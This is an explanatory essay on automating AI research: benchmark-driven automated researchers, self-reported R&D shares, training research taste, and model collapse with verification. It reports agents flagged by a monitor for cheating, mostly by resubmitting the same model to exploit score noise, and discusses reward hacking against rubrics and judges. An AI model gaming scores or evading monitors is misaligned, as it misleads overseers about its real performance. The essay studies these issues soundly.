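Claude Opus 4.8 did much better on research that came with a set of benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had it look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or were in its fellowship programme, so this is partly Anthropic's study of its own model.

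Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

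The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method leaves any benchmark no better than before, its score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving one benchmark and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise. An easy check was therefore not enough by itself, and the agents relied on people to choose and validate several benchmarks that measured the same problem in different ways.

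The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas, which covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. This is weak evidence that the agents are better researchers, because people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and never saw a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which favours lucky results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher $150, so a developer could afford many failed attempts by agents.

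Chen and colleagues started 30 further runs from human ideas, and these did about as well as runs in which the agents chose their own direction. About 74% of the agents' methods used training data that the small model itself had generated. The rules forbade copying a stronger model, so their results are direct evidence that checked, self-generated data can fix specific, measurable faults.

A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope that noise would raise its score. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more focused on its reward might do more damage.

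In a separate early test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The weaker model's data improved the stronger one. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit, while Anthropic's full training has to address many problems the audit doesn't measure.

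Having a score doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. A publishable paper is a higher bar than an improvement on a benchmark, and Opus 4.8 worked in different scaffolds. But an agent that gets a result every half hour can recover from bad judgement in a way that an agent with one paper to write can't. For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect harder problems, which might appear only after an AI has worked for days, to be slower to study.

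### What AI companies report about themselves

OpenAI has announced that it now has an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that the claim is based on the company's own metrics.

According to the same post, over the previous six months people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The success rates therefore cover the tasks whose outcomes are easiest to establish, and are weak evidence of how well the agents do on the rest.

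In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation, though this measures running time rather than useful work. Very little of the text they produced was high-level planning. This is consistent with people making the decisions, though agents could also make decisions in few words. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

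Anthropic's figures use a different scale, from Epoch AI. According to an index the company published in September 2026, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" on more than 90% of the work, meaning it does large parts of the task under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

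These percentages don't give the s in the speed-up formula, because they don't show how much time each task took before or how much faster it goes now. To use made-up speeds as an example, if the 26% goes 20 times faster and nothing else changes, the overall speed-up is about 1.3. If another 64%, roughly the share on which Claude only collaborates, also goes twice as fast, the overall speed-up is about 2.3, and most of that gain comes from work that people still direct closely.

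All of these figures are self-reported. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Small choices can affect such measurements. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative, and it recommended a larger sample.

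Reproducing published research is easier to measure from outside. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a paper and has to get the same results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But the original researchers had already chosen the question and found the answer, so this is again the part of research that is easy to check.

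### Skills that nobody has written down

Tom Reed objects that the remaining skills lack training data as well as easy checks, because so much of the knowledge is tacit. Reed's list in Transformer includes taste, coordination, running clusters, designing experiments, improving the pipelines that generate data, and producing chips. Algorithms that learn more from each example wouldn't help if there were no examples.

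Companies could try to record what their experts do, but Reed expects this to be slow. Reed thinks that if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions, it would still take months to gather enough data to begin. Reed also predicts that the first attempt would fail and researchers would then have to learn how to use this new type of data. Many such delays could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

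The chip factory is a poor example for a software intelligence explosion, which by definition uses roughly the existing hardware. Reed's other examples are stronger. A cluster has measurable outages and idle time, so a model could get some feedback on running one, but practising on a real cluster is expensive. Coordinating research agendas is even harder to practise, because a company can't easily repeat the same year with different decisions.

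Tom Davidson partly agrees. In the Forethought essay, he accepts that what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to transfer only to a limited extent, so companies may have to create data for most parts of the research process. That could mean recording researchers' screens or building environments for a very wide range of tasks.

Davidson's reply relies on the research being done in-house. When a model fails, the company can have AI spend a long time preparing better demonstrations or tests, and can ask its researchers to contribute. This answers the part of Reed's objection about access better than the part about time, because a company that records a researcher's decision today may still have to wait months to learn whether it was good.

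## Can research taste be trained without a clear verifier?

A researcher who picks a weak project may need months or years to find out, and usually never learns how the alternatives would have gone. RLVR compares several attempts at the same task, but a research group that chooses one direction gets only one attempt. The outcome also may not reflect the quality of the idea, because it depends partly on luck and other people's work, such as whether anyone finds a bug or whether another lab releases a dataset the project needs.

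Even if every project ended in clear success or failure, there would be little to learn from each one. Suppose 30% of one researcher's projects succeed and 20% of another's. By the formula used earlier to compare training methods, telling the two apart reliably would take about 290 projects from each, or 145 years of work at two projects a year. A model could learn from every project in a company, which no single researcher can do, but even a large company finishes a limited number of big projects a year.

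Asking experts is quicker, but they disagree. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) cites an analysis of 48 studies of peer review that found agreement between reviewers of 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Where taste might come from

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in April 2026 that models had quite bad taste in many fields, and that their taste was improving substantially more slowly than their general skill as agents. Greenblatt uses "taste" broadly to mean making good judgment calls in cases that aren't straightforward, including decisions about how to structure software. Greenblatt thinks taste may be improving slowly because it comes mostly from pre-training or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't carry over well from other fields. In fields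 with little reinforcement learning, taste would then improve only as fast as pre-training does, which Greenblatt guesses is two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

If that's right, practice on code that is easy to check will mostly improve a model's taste in code, and developers will still need some way to train research taste. But Greenblatt thinks that pre-training might progress especially fast in 2026, and that skill at using resources well on small tasks might transfer fairly easily to larger ones.

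Newer evidence suggests that one part of research taste is improving quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design experiments and learn from the results. The model describes each experiment in words and a fixed coding agent carries it out, so programming skill matters less. Each run gets up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. A model that needs half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

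Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results, measured against the experts', has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be real because progress usually slows late in a run, so a slightly better final score can correspond to a large reduction in computing time.

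These results are compatible with Greenblatt's explanation, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to check. Scoring a solution typically takes less than ten minutes, and the model gets a reliable score after each experiment. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the eight tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the size of the drop is uncertain. The experts had access to the scoring when they set the baseline, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts who also lacked it.

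*TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, but it does provide some evidence about originality. A language model sorted 540 of the models' solutions by novelty and found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. None of the human experts' solutions had one either, so the tasks may not require invention. The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was real. The best of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any single-run gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

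### Citations as an answer key

Choosing problems is the part of taste with the slowest feedback, so researchers have looked for a substitute in the records of past science. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citation counts as that substitute. They assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers matched by field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. They then used GRPO to train a model to read both titles and abstracts, reason about them and predict which paper had more citations, with the actual counts as the answer key.

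The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, just above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no such training. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Part of the gain may therefore come from answering more consistently. This is clearest in the smallest model, which rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. It must usually have chosen by position before training, because its score was so far below 25%.

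The skill generalised fairly well. On papers from 2025, published after the training data ended, the 30-billion-parameter model improved from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science improved by 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics, a little over a third of the gains from training on all fields. The model also improved on pairs of papers linked to the same academic, so it wasn't just recognising the work of famous researchers.

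Tong and colleagues then used a smaller trained judge to teach another model to propose research ideas. The second model reads a paper and writes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. After training, a 30-billion-parameter model's ideas beat the original model's 81.5% of the time.

That result is less impressive than it looks. When the researchers repeated the training with a judge that had never learned from citations, the new ideas' win rate fell only from 81.5% to 73.0%. Citation data therefore accounts for just 8.5 of the 31.5 percentage points by which the ideas beat an even split. Three other language models picked the winners, and nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the model may have learned to write proposals that language models like rather than to propose better research.

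### What journals accepted

Gong and colleagues think citations are a poor signal because they take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. They instead used the journal that published the work, which is known sooner. From published articles in eight social sciences, they extracted short pitches that gave the research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Experts sorted the journals into four tiers, and models learned to predict an article's tier from its pitch.

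Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The accuracy of the best trained models ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best reached 59.2%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6%, and eleven frontier models averaged 31.1%, even though their prompt included a rubric (a list of grading criteria) based on expert standards.

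Much of this advantage may come from learning the boundaries between tiers. The trained models had seen about 4,500 labelled examples from the field of management, while the experts and frontier models had to draw the boundaries themselves. The gap was much smaller when the task was to pick the better of two pitches, which doesn't require the boundaries. A trained version of GPT-4.1 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the same model without the training and 78.7% for GPT-5.2. Models can evidently predict journals' preferences fairly well without this training.

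The trained models were also more confident when they were right. For the 10% of pitches they were most confident about, they were correct 94.6% of the time across the eight fields. A developer could train only on those judgements, although this filter may favour conventional work.

Editors' standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, while the same model trained on newer articles scored 58.3%. Training on the older articles made the model call too many pitches exceptional. Standards in AI research probably change faster than in management, so a model trained this way might need frequent retraining.

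Gong and colleagues found that training a model directly on the labels worked better than reinforcement learning with written reasoning, which reached only 40.3% in management. They suggest that this kind of judgement is hard to put into words. But Tong and colleagues got good results from reinforcement learning with written reasoning, so the difference may be due to the set-up.

### Taste or popularity?

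Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected total number of citations. A model can therefore score perfectly by predicting popularity, regardless of the work's quality. The researchers also tested their judge on two other measures. Its accuracy at predicting which of two papers had higher review scores at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 76.8% to 88.5%, and its accuracy at predicting online attention rose from 78.1% to 86.3%.

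The second result is weak evidence that the model learned to judge quality, because a model that had learned only what attracts attention would also do well. The review scores are better evidence, since reviewers read the whole paper and try to judge its quality. But reviewers may follow the same fashions as the people who cite the paper.

Journal decisions are also biased. Gong and colleagues warn that a model trained on them may favour incremental work and a field's dominant approach. Good taste is most valuable when an unfashionable idea turns out to be right, but citations and journal decisions may both mark such an idea as bad for years.

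The best-known attempts to measure taste across fields have the same problem. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had ten models rate 300 published papers from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. The highest score was 51.8 out of 100, by Qwen-3.8-Max, a model from Alibaba, where most of the paper's researchers work.

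What counts as a correct rating matters more than the ranking. The true score of each paper is a weighted average of seven measures:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Citations | 29.5% |
| Prestige of the journal | 15.3% |
| New combinations of concepts | 12.9% |
| Breadth of references | 11.8% |
| Difference from earlier work | 11.6% |
| Size and international spread of the team | 10.1% |
| Disruption of the existing literature | 8.9% |

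Gao and colleagues set the weights according to how well each measure predicted citations and journal prestige among 998 papers on quantum physics, then used the same weights in all six fields. Popularity therefore counts twice, directly and through the weights of the other measures. One of the 300 papers, a 1998 study of how to cool trapped atoms, scores 79 for disruption but 14 for its team. With a top team score, the same study's total of 46 would have been almost nine points higher.

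Qwen-3.8-Max also had tools that returned each paper's citation count, journal and authors. It scored 51.8 with these tools and 28.1 without them. The tools supplied much of what it had to estimate, so the higher score is weak evidence of whether it could have recognised the papers' value when they were new.

On the three measures closest to originality (new combinations of concepts, difference from earlier work, and disruption), the models' ratings had almost no correlation with the scores used as ground truth. The models may be unable to recognise originality, or the scores may not capture it, since they come from formulas applied to text, topic labels and citation records. Gao and colleagues plan to add ratings from human experts, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

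### From finished papers to unfinished work

Abstracts usually include the results, so anyone judging a project from its abstract has information that wasn't available when the project was chosen. A model could therefore become very good at recognising important findings without getting any better at guessing where to look for them.

Gong and colleagues reduce this problem by removing the results from their pitches. However, every pitch, even in the lowest tier, comes from a finished project that a journal published. The models had no examples of projects that researchers abandoned after six months, and avoiding those is a large part of what a company would want from good taste. Researchers also probably refined their questions after they knew the answers, so even a pitch without results may contain hints that weren't available at the start.

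Being able to criticise research also doesn't guarantee good research choices. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents persisted with weak projects despite their own AI reviewer's criticisms.

### Grading a plan against a paper

Another approach is to grade research plans before anyone carries them out. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes using language models to extract a research goal and a grading rubric from each of a set of scientific papers. A second model writes a plan for reaching the goal, and a frozen copy of that model from before training grades the plan using the rubric, which the planner can't see. The rubric gives the grader an advantage over the planner even though the two started out identical. Human experts don't have to write the rubrics, so the method can cover thousands of papers.

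This approach can also go wrong easily. If the goal and the rubric come from the same passage, the goal may reveal the rubric's criteria, and the model can earn its reward by paraphrasing the goal. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found this leakage in 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets. They reduced it to 3.7% by taking the goal from a paper's background and the criteria from its methods and experiments. In three-way comparisons of the models' plans, models trained on their data won 58.1% of the time, while models trained on an earlier dataset won 28.2%.

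With less leakage, a model has to work out more of the plan itself, but the rubric is still based on one team's approach. Suppose a paper improved a model by filtering its training data, and the planner proposes a change to the architecture that would have worked twice as well. The better plan may get a low grade, because nobody ran the experiment that would have shown its value. Training with rubrics can teach a model to plan as competently as published researchers, which would be useful, but it offers no obvious way to recognise a better plan than theirs.

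### Predicting results

Completed experiments provide a more direct signal. A model predicts an experiment's result from its description, and the developer compares the prediction with the actual result. A model that predicts well can skip experiments that are likely to fail. Developers can also test some of the ideas the model would have rejected to see how they turn out.

Models have improved at predicting the results of AI research. In 2025, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* reported that frontier models such as o3 did no better than chance at picking which of two research ideas would work better, unless researchers adapted them to the task. In October 2026, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five newer models on predicting the effects of 288 changes to solutions for small Kaggle tasks.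 The best model, Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the effect correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variation with the actual results.

Every model underestimated large effects, with Opus 5.5 typically predicting them to be about 60% of their actual size. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, under simple statistical assumptions, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would on average deliver about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

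Real research is probably harder to predict. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, to get a wide spread of results. A research team chooses among ideas that all look promising, and these are harder to tell apart than good ideas and bad ones. Bansal and colleagues also ran each idea only once, so some of the apparent errors may be noise in the results.

A correct prediction isn't always a sign of taste, either. One task was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a huge gain from adding a column showing whether the giver's name was known. A request has a known giver only if somebody granted it, so the column largely reveals the answer. A good researcher would have recognized this as a flaw in the data and removed the column.

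These tests measured what models could already do. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) examined whether experience helps, using more than 2,600 records of experiments that had taken over 171,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Models were clearly better at ranking new experiments when given knowledge drawn from past ones in the same setting. When they could select only a fixed number of experiments, this knowledge raised the best gain they found by 15.8%, or by 11.6% if it came from other settings. It sometimes helped more than switching models or reasoning for longer.

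AI companies have far more records like these than anyone outside, including records of failed experiments. For AI research in particular, this makes experiment prediction the most promising of the substitutes. It is also the most limited by the cost of running experiments. At $2 an hour, the computing behind those 2,600 records would cost about $340,000, and few of a company's records will come from full-size training runs.

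Predicting a result is also different from judging whether it is worth knowing. A model might correctly predict that a new learning-rate schedule will improve a benchmark by 0.3 points but be unable to judge whether the team should spend the next six months on learning-rate schedules.

### Training against the signal

A developer can use an imperfect judge to choose among ideas, or to train a model to produce ideas that the judge rates highly. Choosing is safer. If the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest delivers 70% of the best idea's gain, the developer has still done much better than by picking at random, and running the experiment will expose a bad choice.

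Training is riskier because the model can learn to produce what the judge overrates. A judge that reads only titles and abstracts can't check whether a method works, so the model may raise its reward by promising a more general method or choosing a more fashionable topic, without improving the research. The 73.0% win rate with an untrained judge fits this concern.

Developers can correct such errors more easily for some signals than for others. If a model learns to propose experiments whose results a predictor overestimates, the developer can run a sample of them and retrain the predictor on the actual results. Correcting a citation judge takes longer, because somebody would have to do the research, publish it and wait for citations. Citations might also become less informative if many researchers used models trained to attract them.

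### Is the task unverifiable, or are the models too weak?

Some researchers think people give up on checking too easily. In August 2026, one AI safety researcher asked 12 models, released over a span of about three years, to rebuild an experiment from a 2018 paper on debate between AI systems. In that experiment, a small network learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six visible pixels. Two players then take turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each attempt met.

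The number of requirements that models met rose from GPT-3.5 onward, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so a pass-or-fail test would suggest that the ability appeared suddenly. Early models couldn't build the network or the game correctly. Later ones made subtler mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign, which turned two opponents into partners. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded.

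In 2023, the task would have looked like a poor fit for reinforcement learning, because models' attempts were so bad that a grader using the 14 requirements could hardly have told them apart. Once models could produce partial solutions, the same requirements separated good attempts from bad ones. On this view, research taste may seem unverifiable today partly because models' choices are still too weak to be worth ranking.

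This is a fair reason not to treat "unverifiable" as a permanent property of a task. But reproducing a known result is much weaker evidence of taste than choosing a new one. The researcher could write the list because the original paper had already settled what to build. Nobody has such a list for an experiment that hasn't been invented, and a stronger model doesn't automatically provide one. The test was also small, with one task and three attempts per model, and the newer models may have seen more discussion of the 2018 paper during pre-training.

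The argument is stronger for the parts of taste that experts can put into words. A developer could write a checklist of good habits, such as testing on realistic datasets and measuring the variation between runs before trusting a gain, and reward a model for following them. It's much less clear how to write a checklist for judging whether a research question was worth asking.

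## Does training on its own outputs degrade a model, and does checking prevent it?

A model's outputs are only a sample of what it has learned, so they leave something out. If the next model learns only from that sample, it can't recover what is missing. Over several generations, these losses can add up to model collapse. How serious this gets depends heavily on what developers do with their old data and whether they check the new data.

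### A bell curve that shrinks

Suppose a statistician measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal distribution to them. The statistician then throws the measurements away, draws 100 artificial heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process with each new curve. The model is just two numbers, a mean and a variance.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. On average it comes out slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With n samples per round, the expected variance after k rounds is:

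((n − 1) / n)ᵏ × the original variance

With n = 100, the variance falls to 99% of its original value after one round, about 37% after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500, by which point the artificial people are all nearly the same height.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the standard correction for this bias, doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses the corrected version, in which the expected variance stays constant but the variance in any single run still goes to zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. After 100 rounds, about half of all runs have lost nearly two-thirds of their variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average up.

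The number of rounds until collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, n, so collapse is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues also study a model that learns only how often each word occurs and then writes a new corpus of the same size. A word that appeared once in the original has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, and once gone it can't come back. Their formula gives it roughly a one in six chance of lasting ten rounds, while a word that appeared 100 times will almost certainly last that long.

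A model trained on its own outputs loses rare material first. This could hurt AI research, because an unusual proof technique or a little-known way of debugging a training run may appear in only a handful of documents.

### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed a similar decline in a language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This gave them an artificial dataset the same size as the original, which they used to train the next model, and they repeated the process with each new model.

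The researchers measured the damage with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later models were trained without any of the original text, performance fell by an amount the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", though the models remained far better than the untuned one. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance degraded only slightly.

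Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they also produced some text the first model would never have written. By the fifth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a passage about something that "had been translated into more than 100" languages.

Some of the decline probably came from Shumailov and colleagues' use of beam search to generate the text. Beam search looks for high-probability sequences instead of sampling at random, so each dataset was less varied than random samples from the same model would have been. Their conclusion is about "indiscriminate" use of generated text, and people often omit that qualification when they cite the result.

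### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that most earlier studies replaced the old data in every round. They asked what happens if developers add the new data to the old instead.

The answer can be calculated exactly for linear regression. The table gives the error of later models as a multiple of E, the expected error of the first model, which learns from real data.

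| Number of models trained so far | Replace the data | Replace it with a steadily growing synthetic set | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

If developers replace the data, each round adds a full helping of new noise, so the error of the nth model is nE. If they keep everything, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the total when it arrives. Its noise then shifts the model by only 1/i as much, and adds only 1/i² as much squared error:

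E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. The middle column shows that having more data accounts for only part of the benefit. A growing dataset made entirely of the latest model's outputs slows the decline, but the error still increases without limit.

Small language models behaved much the same way. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 million to 126 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The smallest model started with a test loss of 1.82 (lower is better). After four generations, its loss was 2.39 when each generation's data replaced the earlier data and 1.74 when the data accumulated. After ten generations of replacement, it was 2.91. When sampling favoured the most probable tokens more strongly, ten generations of replacement raised the loss to 9.85.

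The larger datasets also gave the models more training steps, so the fall from 1.82 to 1.74 doesn't show that the synthetic stories taught them anything new. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written even the "real" stories, so every model in the experiment learned from synthetic data, and the outcome depended on whether the researchers kept the better data from these stronger models.

Accumulation worked less well for images. In a sequence of face-generating models, the error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and details such as glasses became rarer.

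### What later work changed

Limiting the error does not strictly require keeping human data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) considers the simpler problem of estimating the mean of a normal distribution. If the synthetic sample doubles in size every round, the expected squared error never exceeds twice that of the original estimate, because the extra noise terms (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to one. The paper also acknowledges that needing so much data is a drawback. The tenth round would need 1,024 times as much data as the original sample.

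*FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested a harsher version of accumulation. At each stage, the newest model rewrote the entire dataset, and the researchers then added a fixed amount of fresh human text. The human share fell from 100% to about a sixth over six stages. The researchers couldn't reliably observe collapse in fewer than six stages. They delayed collapse by ignoring, during training, any token to which the model already gave a high probability. Models are especially confident about their own text, so this rule mostly removes the influence of generated material.

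Some researchers remain much more pessimistic. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that larger models are more prone to it. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing from round to round. Others mean that a model is worse than the one that generated its data, or that adding more data no longer brings the usual improvement. A company could easily avoid growing errors and still end up paying for a trillion synthetic tokens that barely improve its model.

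Avoiding decline isn't enough to drive a feedback loop, and keeping old data gives the next model no new information about which outputs are right.

### How good does the check have to be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied how much checking a model's outputs can help. They trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices and counted answers within 1% of the true value as correct. The model's normal answer was correct 20.2% of the time. The model could often produce a correct answer but not pick it out. When it generated 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time.

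They then trained new models from scratch on the first model's answers. Even with 10 million unchecked examples, 50 times the original training set, the new model was worse than the first. When it was trained only on answers that passed a perfect check, its accuracy was almost double the first model's.

Training on answers accepted by a much weaker verifier, which let through every correct answer and about half of the wrong ones, still produced a model that beat the original. On those figures, only about a third of the accepted answers were correct, compared with a fifth before filtering. The verifier was set to accept wrong answers at random, so its mistakes gave the new model no consistent error to learn.

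Feng and colleagues also worked out when checking succeeds in a simple classification problem with two possible labels and unlimited data. Let e be the share of the generated labels that are wrong, a the share of correct labels that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong labels that it accepts. Training on the accepted labels gives a perfect classifier if:

e < a / (a + b)

The accepted data contain more correct labels than wrong ones only if the share of wrong labels before checking is below a limit. Without a check, correct and wrong labels are accepted at the same rate, and the limit is 50%. If the verifier accepts 95% of correct labels and 2% of wrong ones, the limit is about 98%. Above the limit, the new model learns the opposite of the right answer. This abrupt reversal depends on there being only two labels. Most research tasks have many possible wrong answers, so correct answers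 may not need a majority.

A stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and tried several ways of choosing which to train on. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but training on the summaries it chose was about as good as training on a random selection. Llama-2's own choices worked better, possibly because it chose summaries that were easy to learn from. These summaries also came from a pool covering far more articles than Llama-2 had been trained on, so the articles added new information.

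The best results came from choosing the generated summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Training on the top 12.5% beat training on all of the human summaries. But this check only works if people have already summarised every article, so it is a poor guide to tasks that nobody has done.

### Where repeated checking leads

These experiments involve one round of checking and retraining, but a software intelligence explosion would need many. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines many rounds in linear regression, using a verifier that can be wrong.

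The model is a set of coefficients, which the researchers first estimate from a small real dataset. The verifier has its own coefficients. In each round, the current model generates data with some noise, the verifier accepts the points that are close enough to its own predictions, and the researchers refit the model using only the accepted points. The verifier's bias is the distance between its coefficients and the true ones. Its selectivity is how close a point has to be to its predictions to be accepted.

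After one round, the model's expected squared error has three parts:

- the noise from using a limited number of accepted synthetic points, which shrinks as their number grows
- what remains of the random error in the original estimate after filtering
- the squared error that comes from the verifier's bias

Filtering reduces the second part because it discards points far from the verifier's predictions, and such points are often far from the truth too. But it also pulls the model towards the verifier's mistakes. One round therefore helps most when real data is scarce, which makes the original estimate noisy, and when the verifier is fairly accurate and accepts plenty of points.

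Over many rounds, the verifier's bias dominates the model's error. Each round shrinks the distance between the model and the verifier by at least a constant factor, apart from sampling noise. If the number of accepted points keeps growing, that noise disappears and the model converges to the verifier's coefficients, whether or not they are right. A more selective verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the coefficients the model converges to.

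For example, suppose the true value of a coefficient is 10, the verifier's value is 11, and the model's first estimate is 8. If each round removes 20% of the distance between the model and the verifier, and there is no sampling noise, the estimates go like this:

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 8.60 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 9.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 10.02 | 0.02 |
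| 10 | 10.68 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 10.97 | 0.97 |

For five rounds, the model's estimate gets closer to the true value. It then moves past it, and the verifier's error replaces the model's own. The model still ends up more accurate than it started, because the verifier was more accurate than the original model. If the first estimate had been 9.5, the same verifier would have left the model twice as far from the truth as when it started. A developer who measured progress with the verifier would see steady improvement in every case.

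If the verifier has no bias, the model converges to the truth. Sheen and Zhou get a similar result with a verifier that measures errors exactly. The error inherited from the first model shrinks by a constant factor each round if the verifier's tolerance is small compared with the noise in the generated data, but can't fall quickly if the tolerance is large. Moderate noise can help, because it produces some points that correct the model's mistakes.

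Yi and colleagues also tested their theory on images. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, and a verifier on up to 60,000. In each round they kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic, and retrained the generator on them. After 40 rounds with the strongest verifier, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality (lower is better). A generator trained directly on 60,000 images scored 17.56. With weaker verifiers the gains levelled off early or reversed, and without a verifier the images degraded badly.

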